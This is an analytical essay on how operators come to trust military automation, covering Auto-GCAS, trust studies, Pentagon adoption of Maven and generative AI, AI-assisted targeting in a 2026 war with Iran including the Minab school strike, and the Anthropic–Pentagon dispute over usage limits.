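*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews. Pilots generally liked the system and, in the researchers' judgment, trusted it about as much as it deserved. Their trust grew as it performed reliably and saved lives. They kept a "healthy skepticism", as the researchers call it, and tended to blame the hardware when something went wrong. Pilots also said that activations did not harm reputations, which surprised the researchers.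 The belief that only weak pilots needed saving had apparently faded somewhat.

Few pilots can have learned to trust the collision-avoidance system by being saved by it. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, with more than 600 F-16s carrying the system, or about one rescue for every 50 aircraft. (The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is slightly older.) Most pilots therefore knew that the system had never bothered them and that it had saved someone else. They learned of the rescues from stories or cockpit videos, such as Lockheed Martin's video of an unconscious student pilot whose aircraft pulls itself out of a dive. A few dramatic successes can evidently change the minds of a whole profession, provided that nothing in daily use contradicts them.

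More trust brought a new risk that pilots might fly lower because they expected the system to catch them, which would cancel some of the safety it was supposed to add. Three of the 15 test pilots thought that having the system would change how people fly, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower with it. Test pilots disagreed about whether the arrows on the display should be on by default, since a pilot could use them to judge how close to the ground he dared to go. The same concern came up in the squadron interviews.

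### How far the case carries

Auto-GCAS is conventional automation, not machine learning. According to AFRL, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It compares a predicted flight path with a map, using rules that engineers wrote. The case is therefore limited evidence about a system like Maven, which uses computer vision to identify objects such as missile launchers in blurred images.

The pilots could also judge Auto-GCAS unusually well. They know where the ground is and when they would have pulled up, so they notice a needless intervention at once. An analyst who approves a wrongly labelled target may not find out for months, if ever. Auto-GCAS only has to avoid terrain, but an enemy who knows that software is looking for his launchers will try to hide them or build decoys. The pilots' habit of blaming hardware may also make less sense for image classifiers. A faulty sensor can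 be replaced, and the pilot's opinion of the software need not change. When a classifier confuses a bus with a launcher, the software itself is at fault and may repeat the mistake.

Pilots may be slower to trust other cockpit software. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) considers systems that would monitor the pilot's own condition. If such a system inferred that the pilot was overloaded and abruptly took control, it could surprise him, threaten his professional identity and make him less willing to rely on it later. Auto-GCAS also takes control abruptly, but the pilot can see why by looking out of the window.

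The order in which the engineers worked probably does carry over, because it doesn't depend on the kind of software. They first found out what would make users switch the system off, then removed it, and then let users come to trust the system through experience.

### Trust that falls as well as rises

Trust in Auto-GCAS mostly moved in one direction, but a Canadian test programme found that trust varied more within a single flight. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined about 200 hours of test flights, made between 2021 and 2023, in which a two-seat aeroplane could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself with a pilot on board or on the ground. Three engineers and two test pilots reviewed the cockpit videos and flight data and plotted how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment.

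One curve tracked the pilot's trust in the autopilot, and another tracked how much trust each task demanded. The pilot was assumed to take over when the demand exceeded the trust. In cruise, the software always flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot, and the pilot's trust slowly rose. At take-off the demand rose, and the pilot kept a hand over the switch that disconnects the autopilot. If the nose dipped just after lift-off, the pilot felt stress and distrust even when the movement was safe. The demand was highest on landing. On the ground, where little could go wrong, pilots sometimes took over simply because they thought the software taxied too slowly.

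In some tests, either the pilot or the software had to rock the aircraft back and forth to measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger movements when they did this themselves, although they knew that the software had finer control. The study is weak evidence because it relies on five people reconstructing their feelings from old videos, and several of the researchers work for Ribbit, the company that makes the software. Still, it is useful to distinguish how much someone trusts a system from how much trust a situation demands. A soldier may trust a targeting aid as much as ever but override it because the next decision is more dangerous. This would fit the Israeli soldiers' reluctance to approve AI-supported strikes when many civilians were at risk.

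Operators will also increasingly supervise several machines at once, and one bad machine could make them trust the others less. Earlier laboratory research found this "pull-down effect". *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports an Air Force test of the effect on 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, the pilots watched four drones for errors and picked one to attack a ground target. Four of the scenarios included a drone that made mistakes.

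The pilots' trust in the other three drones did not drop significantly, though they reported a heavier mental workload from the unreliable one. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect, and Joseph Lyons, who led both this study and one of those on Auto-GCAS, warned against relying on it too much. If the result holds up, one failing drone should not turn experienced crews against drones in general, but the same may not be true of conscripts with a few weeks' training.

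Neither of these studies involved soldiers handling AI-enabled weapons, but the US Army has measured such soldiers' trust directly, in work for a centre that the Pentagon set up in 2023 to study calibrated trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live firing. Some soldiers were surveyed repeatedly, so the data can show how their trust changed with use. Eleven members of one platoon, for example, filled in questionnaires about an armed drone before training, after training, after platoon missions and after company missions.

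The researchers had not yet reported whether trust rose or fell, partly because of problems with the questionnaire and the weapons. The questions did not group together as they should if they all measured trust, and some asked about two things at once. Eighteen soldiers in three groups were to use a drone that performed well or badly depending on the group, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators finished a round of practice. The soldiers presumably learned something about the equipment but perhaps not much about AI, because they could not find out how well a broken drone picked targets.

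### AI tools in service

Officials publish numbers of users, rather than measurements of trust, for AI that armed forces already use. According to Harper, Pentagon official James Mazol said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when President Trump's second administration began, and that 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil by September 2026.

The reported user counts are hard to reconcile. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million "daily users" in June. If that were right, daily use would have fallen by two thirds by September, when Mazol reported that half a million people used the tools nearly every day. The June figure much more likely covers everyone who had ever logged in, which would fit with a total of 1.7 million three months later. Neither total fits easily with the 2 million weekly users that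 Graham reported.

Much of this use was ordered. Joint Base San Antonio told its staff that, when GenAI.mil opened, Hegseth wrote that he expected "every member of the department to log in" and make AI part of their daily work. Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* repeated the instruction when the portal gained more chatbots. At the launch, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, staff found a pop-up on their screens urging them to use AI, and several feared that someone had hacked the network.

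Many staff didn't follow the order to use the portal, so the usage figures give some idea of what people chose. By Mazol's figures, 1.3 million of the department's 3 million people had still not used it after nine months, and only one in six used it nearly every day. Since five out of six people didn't fully follow the order, it can't be the main reason the remaining half a million did. They probably find the tools useful, or have desk jobs where the tools are useful. By April 2026, staff had also built some 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks for them. Building an agent takes more effort than logging in, although nobody has said how many are still running.

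Even willing daily use does not show that users' trust is calibrated. GenAI.mil displays a reminder to double-check everything it produces, but user counts include people whether or not they do so. Those who check nothing may well seem more enthusiastic than those who check every line.

Maven is closer to combat, and its use grew after the campaign against Iran began. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Mazol as saying that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. He said people across the department ask for it as soon as they have seen what it can do. Pilots came to accept Auto-GCAS the same way, with a visible success followed by demand from people who had not experienced it themselves. Yet Mazol also said that the Pentagon was spreading Maven to all its commands, and its leaders had already decided to make it permanent.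 The total therefore counts users in units that were sent the software as well as those in units that asked for it. Mazol was also describing users' demand on their behalf, at a time when he wanted Congress to pay for more computing power.

His colleague Cameron Stanley was more specific, saying that operators rebuild the process developers give them to improve it. If that happens widely, it is a better sign of acceptance than logins, because people rarely improve a tool they intend to avoid. However, this account comes from an official whose job is to promote AI.

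The clearest evidence that people use these tools by choice comes from those who wanted to keep one despite orders to stop. In March 2026, Hegseth told the department to stop using Anthropic's products. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors said they were reluctant to give up the products because they thought them better than the alternatives, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some were slow to comply, and others prepared to return to Claude once the dispute was over. One contractor said the department's IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

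Obedience cannot explain this preference, since obeying meant switching systems. But the staff preferred one AI system to another, and their reluctance to switch may partly reflect the nuisance of learning a new one. That reluctance also changed little. By September, officials expected to finish moving classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had missed an earlier target of the end of August, but a Korean report citing the BBC attributes the delay to the number of systems that had Claude built into them, not to reluctant users (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

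The episode still matters to the question of backlash because operators' doubts can slow the spread of military AI from within, but here some operators were resisting its removal. The contractor's remark suggests that they were wary at first and that using it changed their minds. It is unclear whether they had good reasons for the change.

### Why a good record can mislead

A small calculation shows how experience can wear away doubt, and where that goes wrong. Suppose an operator judges a system by counting. He estimates its reliability as the number of successes he has in mind divided by the number of successes and failures together. Before he has used it he is unsure, which one can represent as 2 imagined successes and 2 imagined failures, or an estimate of 50 per cent. If he then sees *s* successes and *f* failures, his estimate becomes

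(2 + s) / (4 + s + f)

Suppose the system fails once in a thousand uses. The chance that it gets through 200 uses without failing is 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent. The operator will therefore most likely see a perfect record, and his estimate of its reliability will rise to 202/204, or about 99 per cent. He has good reason to doubt the system less, and is even a little too cautious, since the true figure is 99.9 per cent. The test pilots likewise ended up just below the ideal line.

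Then the enemy starts jamming, and true reliability drops to 90 per cent. The operator expects about one failure in a hundred uses but now gets about one in ten. His reasoning was sound, but it was based on 200 uses before the jamming began. He may not notice the change at once, because he still has a 59 per cent chance of getting through five jammed uses without a failure.

| Situation | Successes and failures in mind | His estimate | True reliability |
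|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | 2 and 2 | 50% | 99.9% |
| After 200 uses without failure | 202 and 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| Jamming begins | 202 and 2 | 99% | 90% |
| After 50 jammed uses, 5 of them failures | 247 and 7 | 97% | 90% |
| After 100 jammed uses, 10 of them failures | 292 and 12 | 96% | 90% |
| Separate count for jamming, after 50 uses | 47 and 7 | 87% | 90% |

After 100 uses under jamming, the operator still expects one failure in 25, because the earlier successes outweigh the new failures in his count. If he starts a new count when the jamming begins, his estimate after 50 uses is within three percentage points of the true failure rate, and slightly too high rather than too low.

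People do not update this neatly. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) reports driving-simulator experiments in which trust in an automated car rose step by step, dipped after a malfunction and then recovered as the drive went on. One failure after 200 successes should lower the operator's estimate by only half a percentage point, but a real person may well react more strongly at first. It is sensible for trust to recover if the fault was a one-off, but not if it was the first sign of jamming.

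Some operators seem to judge a system's reliability separately for different situations. Railway signallers in *Understanding Is Key* all agreed that their automatic route-setting system worked well in normal running, and strongly disagreed that it worked well when trains were disrupted, but they left it switched on. The researchers suggest that signallers learn when to trust the system and take over the rest of the time, though this means it helps them least when they are busiest. To do the same, a drone operator needs to know that somebody is jamming him and that the jamming affects the software as well as the video link, whereas signallers can see that trains are running late.

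Any count of a system's successes also depends on the operator noticing its failures. If he spots only half of them and records the rest as successes, even a fresh count under jamming will settle near 95 per cent instead of the true 90, however long he continues. A pilot notices every needless pull-up, but an officer who approves dozens of targets a day will hear about only some of the wrong ones, and the more he trusts the system, the less likely he is to look for the others.

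## American use of AI in the Iran war and the resistance it met

American officers had to approve targets extraordinarily quickly after the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The war is a test of both backlash and the incentive to lead, because signs of both appeared in the United States within a few months. The Pentagon gave its targeting software to more units and asked Congress for more computing power. Lawmakers demanded answers about a bombed school, public support for the war fell, and the company whose language model had helped choose targets fought the government in court.

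### The bombing campaign

US Central Command ran the campaign with the Maven Smart System, which by then included Anthropic's Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that the command used the two together to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the Arms Control Association, officers could ask for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders in order of strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and propose a new list within minutes. American and Israeli strikes on the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei.

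By the White House's count, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the number hit on the opening day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same total after one month, probably because of rounding.

It is hard to say how much of this speed came from AI. CSIS puts the first day at ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison with 2003 is more useful because it is between two real wars. But it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that changed in 23 years, including the weapons.

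Aircraft, munitions and the time people needed for checking presumably set the campaign's pace after the first day, since the targeting software was probably fast enough. Kane and Chaudhry cite the book *Project Maven* for the claim that the programme has reached 5,000 targets in a single day. At that rate, 13,000 targets would have taken less than three days.

The earlier exercises, in which about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000, also do not show how many people Central Command needed against Iran.

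Wartime figures from the Pentagon, reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, show that classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next and unclassified use by 38 per cent. Peak daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, rose by 4,425 per cent, or about 45-fold, and at one point reached some 20 billion. Since overall use less than doubled, most of the extra tokens probably came from heavier tasks, such as processing longer documents or running software agents that work through files by themselves. Token counts are a poor measure of results, because an agent stuck in a loop can use tokens as fast as one doing useful work.

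The total of 13,000 also doesn't show what AI did for each target. Maven may have found a launcher in a satellite image, matched an aircraft to a bunker that analysts had known about for years, or only shown both on a map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, cites the whole total as an achievement of Maven.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other death counts range from about 150 to 175.

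The school stood next to an Iranian military base and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, but that the administration had not directly accepted blame. By late November, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

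The outdated record is well documented, but AI's part in the strike is less certain, and reports of it have changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In July, three people told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's target-development platform had itself displayed such alerts, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026).

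In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

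These accounts are more compatible than the phrase "humans, not AI" implies. People failed to update a record, the software passed it on as a target, and officers may have trusted the resulting list too much to check it. Such trust would be automation bias, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed people describing an unpublished review. These sources can have their own reasons for assigning blame, since targeting officers look better if the software misled them, and people who promote the software look better if the officers were careless.

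Speed could have contributed even if the software worked as designed. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Re-checking old intelligence then becomes the slow part of the job, and so the part a hurried staff is most tempted to skip.

*The Latest Chapter in American Military Muddling*, a 2026 Noema essay by the long-time defence analyst Arquilla, makes a broader case against this haste. Arquilla writes that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and 10 hospitals in the following weeks. He puts the average at about 500 targets a day, or just under three minutes for each. But this calculation treats Central Command as one team working on one target at a time. Many teams work in parallel, and analysts may have studied some targets for years before the war, so the average is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked a given building. It also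 does not show what part Maven played in the other strikes on schools and hospitals.

Poor image recognition is a separate worry. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then. Better recognition still might not have saved the school, because the military's database already had the wrong label for it.

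Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI. With Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it made dozens of changes to the system, which can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. But Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's authoritative databases. Its flags also help only if staff act on them, and if CNN's sources are right, staff had ignored similar warnings before Minab.

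Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them." He said the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether a strike hit the right target. The changes to Maven address some of this, but they came after the deaths and focus on checks before a strike.

Members of Congress have mainly asked for information. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections to release them. Congressional Democrats are also pushing a bill to ban AI from making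 life-and-death decisions in war, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. Depending on its wording, such a law might not affect Maven, since the Pentagon says that Maven only recommends targets and that commanders make the decisions.

### Fast targeting in an unfinished war

American aircrews seem to have clearly benefited from AI. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, says it has cut the time it takes to get threat intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A jet flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 260 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning that took that long could arrive well after the danger had passed.

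Conley's figures appear in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force lieutenant colonel. She sees the war as proof that AI can speed up operations, but warns that analysts still have to know when to question its recommendations. She also cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region.

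By late November, however, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Cooper's claim may be literally true, since "degraded" does not mean "destroyed". But Iran could still keep most tankers out of the strait after nine months, so it retained much of its power to threaten others.

In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran. Faster targeting gets a military through such a list sooner, but it can't supply a plan for what to do if the enemy is still fighting afterward. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, AI did some strategic harm by giving leaders an impressive daily number that was a poor measure of whether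 they were winning. The evidence for that is thin, since leaders in earlier wars mistook bomb counts for progress without AI.

Arquilla's examples support the same point. The United States flattened North Korean cities and dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany, yet it only drew in Korea and lost in Vietnam. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out through weeks of strategic bombing and fell only when aircraft began to support friendly troops on the ground. So his argument is more about bombing than about AI. He thinks AI has done well in other military work, including maintenance, logistics and the small drones that support Ukrainian troops, and he expects more from it there than in strategic bombing.

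The campaign is thus much better evidence that AI helped operationally than that it helped strategically, although a slower campaign without Maven might have gone worse. The difference between operational and strategic gains affects who reacts and how. Military planners in other countries can admire the speed of targeting even if the war achieved little, while American voters bear the consequences of the whole war.

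### What the war polls measure

The war went badly by those voters' standards. Only about one in three Americans supported it in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in July, the lowest share since its early days (Erickson and Lange, 2026, *Just one in three Americans back Iran war*). In the same poll, 69 per cent said President Trump had not clearly explained its goals. In November, 71 per cent wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the war (Lange, 2026, *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*). Even Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeat in the elections on 3 November.

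These answers do not measure opposition to AI. Someone who wants the war to end may still believe that Maven kept American pilots alive, and a supporter of the war may dislike the idea of software choosing targets. Unclear goals would be a reason to oppose the war whatever technology the military used, and Americans turned against the Vietnam war without AI being an issue. Polls on autonomous weapons do not measure opposition to AI in this war either, because they cover a different kind of system from Maven.

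A survey experiment that told some respondents about Maven's role, and others about both Maven and Minab, could show whether AI made the war less popular. Without one, citing the 71 per cent as backlash against military AI assumes that AI contributed to that figure, which the poll does not show.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

Companies and their workers objected to military AI long before the Iran war. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop helping Project Maven analyse drone video. Google withdrew from the project and then adopted AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

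The protest had a lasting effect on Google but little on the Pentagon. Palantir replaced Google, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025. It has since agreed to provide its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and an official boasted in August 2026 that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

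The protesters may still have achieved what they wanted for those years, since some probably cared most about whether their own work would help kill people. But a walkout from one company can limit military AI only if no other company can do the job, and in 2018 another could.

More than 1,300 AI workers have called on the United States to slow AI development as a whole, which is not necessarily a protest against military use. People inside the Trump administration and elsewhere have answered, "What about China?", because they fear losing a lead they estimate at about six months. They would give much the same answer to a protest against military use.

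### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's resistance in 2026 was narrower than that of Google's staff, who had wanted Google to leave Maven. Anthropic had sought military work. It was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024, and it signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.

The conflict began when the two sides renegotiated that contract. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. It also wanted to remove restrictions it had previously accepted on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in their Pentagon work. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using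 Claude within six months.

Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance did not cover Claude's work in Maven, where it summarised intelligence on Iran and helped rank targets for people to approve. Anthropic could therefore have won the argument completely without removing any target from the list. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) notes that Central Command kept using Claude in the opening strikes, although Trump had told agencies and contractors to cut ties with Anthropic.

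The dispute was largely about who decides how the armed forces use a commercial model. The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government answers to voters for its wars, while a company that can withdraw or restrict a tool has some power over operations without that accountability. But "any lawful use" offers little protection where the law is out of date or doesn't cover a use, and a supplier may reasonably decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. A buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can also buy from another company, so the supply-chain designation looks more like a penalty than a purchasing decision.

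Two courts have ruled differently on that penalty. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

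Both rulings could stand because they had different legal bases. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), but the September ruling still stood in mid-November. That ruling's reasoning could apply to any company that updates its own models, since updates let it influence them. A supplier thinking of asking for limits now has to consider that it could lose its own Pentagon contract and also other customers who sell to the Pentagon.

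### A ban with exceptions

The ban proved hard to carry out. In mid-July, the Air Force wrote to many of the country's biggest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September from the software they used for weapons and control systems. Contractors that did not comply could lose all their Pentagon work. By mid-August, the same companies had heard that they could disregard the instruction for now.

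The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and helps protect military networks, never had to stop using Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. Its senior officials argued that without Mythos, the agency would find it far harder to discover and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. Current and former officials said critical tests were also under way to see whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior official said shutting it down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

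Stanley has used the same phrase against calls to slow AI development. In the NSA's case, that reasoning protected the company the government was trying to punish. The incentive to lead had started to weaken the ban, because the United States would have lost an advantage by enforcing it fully.

A company that wants to limit military use of its models has the most leverage when it is well ahead of its competitors, as the replacement of Claude in Maven and the NSA's exemption show. Claude was valuable in Maven, but other companies offered models that could do similar work. Officials exempted the NSA apparently because they believed Mythos had no adequate substitute. A company with such a lead also faces the strongest pressure to cooperate.

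The resistance slowed the Pentagon and created extra work. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not easily start using another, because classified networks require so much integration work. The Pentagon missed its first target date for moving classified work to other models, and staff who preferred Claude had to learn other tools. These problems do not seem to have stopped any missions, and Pentagon officials say the military kept immediate access to the world's most advanced AI throughout.

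### Where the work went

On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply leading AI models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, this followed the dispute with Anthropic, and Michael said the department would "never again" depend on a single model. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, are among the companies that reached agreements. According to IBTimes UK, a senior military official has acknowledged that xAI's Grok helped with the strikes on Iran. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that its products would probably work with other companies' models in future.

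Anthropic's stand therefore moved military AI work to other suppliers without reducing it. It may also have left the next company that objects with less leverage. When only one company's models ran on those networks, its refusal left a gap that took months to fill. Now that there are eight companies, the Pentagon can replace an ordinary supplier more quickly, although it might still struggle to replace a model as unusual as Mythos.

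The effect on the terms of military use is less certain. The Pentagon punished a supplier for keeping limits that the Pentagon had once accepted, and the September ruling let the punishment stand, which gives other companies a reason to accept looser terms. But the California ruling gives them some protection if the government retaliates for what they say, and a successful rehearing would give them more. Any company that wants limits also now knows to settle their exact wording before the armed forces depend on its product.

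### Adoption after the war began

Pentagon leaders have used the war to argue for adopting AI faster. DefenseScoop reports that Stanley cited the Iran campaign as proof that AI is useful while the department prepared to expand its computing power. James Mazol, another senior official, directly linked the doubling of Maven's users between January and September to the war.

| Measure | Before the war | Since it began |
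|---|---|---|
| Maven users | About 50,000 (January 2026) | More than 100,000 (September 2026) |
| Suppliers of leading models on the most classified networks | 1 | 8 (May 2026) |
| Maven's place in the budget | Contract with a ceiling above $1 billion | Order to make it a program of record; $2.3 billion requested together with a companion system |

Mazol's figures are less striking given Maven's earlier growth. Palantir claims that the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS gives a reported figure of more than 20,000 for May 2025. At that rate, Maven would have had about 50,000 users in January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 by September. The actual number could be well above the "more than 100,000" reported, but that figure is no evidence that the war made the user base grow faster. The much larger jump in tokens suggests that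 the war changed how intensively people used the system more than how many people used it.

Other parts of the expansion also originated before the war. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, published in January, created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not imposed by statute. It also called for adopting new leading models within 30 days of their release. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the memo on Maven's permanent funding on 9 March, only ten days into the war. He said the funding was needed to keep an advantage in making decisions with data and to connect the services' command systems, a project that dates from 2019.

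The war probably made these plans easier to defend, even if it didn't start them. In June, just over three months after Minab, national policy still pushed harder for fielding AI quickly than for checking it. A presidential national security memorandum that month repeated the demand for rapid deployment and instructed agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers." It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, it neither named an office to take charge of that nor directed money to it.

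Since then, the main obstacle to adoption has been a shortage of capacity. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. It has added suppliers without a matching increase in the people and facilities that evaluate their models. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that fewer than half the department's employees were using AI in June, and that it was unclear whether their work was any good. The 1,775% matches a rise from 80,000 users to 1.5 million, so it mainly reflects how few people used such tools at the start.

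Computing power is another constraint. Stanley said in May that his biggest fear was "really not the adversary at this point" but whether the department could keep up with its own users' demand. Harper reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme to build government-owned data centres for classified work and put portable computing equipment near the front. Mazol called it one of the department's main legislative goals.

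Stanley also wants AI to help supply forces through a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days, because the Pentagon has tended to underestimate how long its wars will last. The disappointing course of the Iran war has thus become another reason to adopt AI, in this case for logistics, a use that fewer people are likely to protest.

Opposition to the war may first affect military AI directly through Congress. Voters have elected a Democratic majority, and most Americans want it to end the war. Its members can refuse money for data centres or attach conditions to it. They could do so to punish the administration for the war, to force the release of the Minab findings, or because they want limits on AI. They could also end the war and still fund AI Arsenal in full, arguing that China will not stop building.

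## How China, Russia and Ukraine respond to each other's and America's gains

The claim that China will not stop building military AI leaves open why it is building. China may be responding to what American forces have shown AI can do for them, in which case American restraint might slow it down. Or it may be following its own plans, which did not begin in response to American success and would continue despite American protest. The same question applies to Russia and Ukraine, which have spent years adapting to each other's drones.

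When a rival gains from a new technology, a state can copy the technology, which is called emulation. It can counter the technology by jamming the rival's signals, deceiving its sensors or dispersing the forces it would target. It can also offset the gain by getting a similar result from something cheaper, or seek limits on the technology. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a magazine summary of Horowitz's book of the same name, adds forming alliances and moving towards neutrality. Most states mix these responses. Two states that copy each other end up with similar arsenals, while a state with good decoys can make its rival's technology less useful without owning anything like it.

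### China after the Gulf War

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that competition leads states to copy the most successful military practices of the strongest states. Resende-Santos (2007) extended this theory to explain why Argentina, Brazil and Chile modelled their armies on European ones around 1900. But competition is constant and armies change only occasionally, so the theory does not predict when a state will copy, or whether it will look for a countermeasure instead.

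In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition used stealth aircraft and precision-guided bombs to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait in six weeks. *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel, 2018) reconstructs China's response from Chinese officers' memoirs, speeches and biographies. Within days of the war's end, the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, ordered the whole army to study it. The commission concluded that high technology was becoming decisive, and that China would probably face such a war and was badly unprepared. That June, Jiang Zemin, the party leader, said, "We really do lag far behind in weapons and equipment."

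| Date | Chinese step | Time since the Gulf War ended |
|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | Army-wide study of the war | Days |
| January 1993 | New strategy for "high-technology" local wars | 22 months |
| December 1995 | New training programme | Almost 5 years |
| 1998 | New department for weapons design and procurement | About 7 years |
| January 1999 | New doctrine for joint operations by land, sea and air forces | Almost 8 years |

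When Jiang introduced the new strategy, Chinese leaders considered their region safer than at any time since 1949, so they were not responding to an immediate threat. The case is therefore a good example of a demonstration effect.

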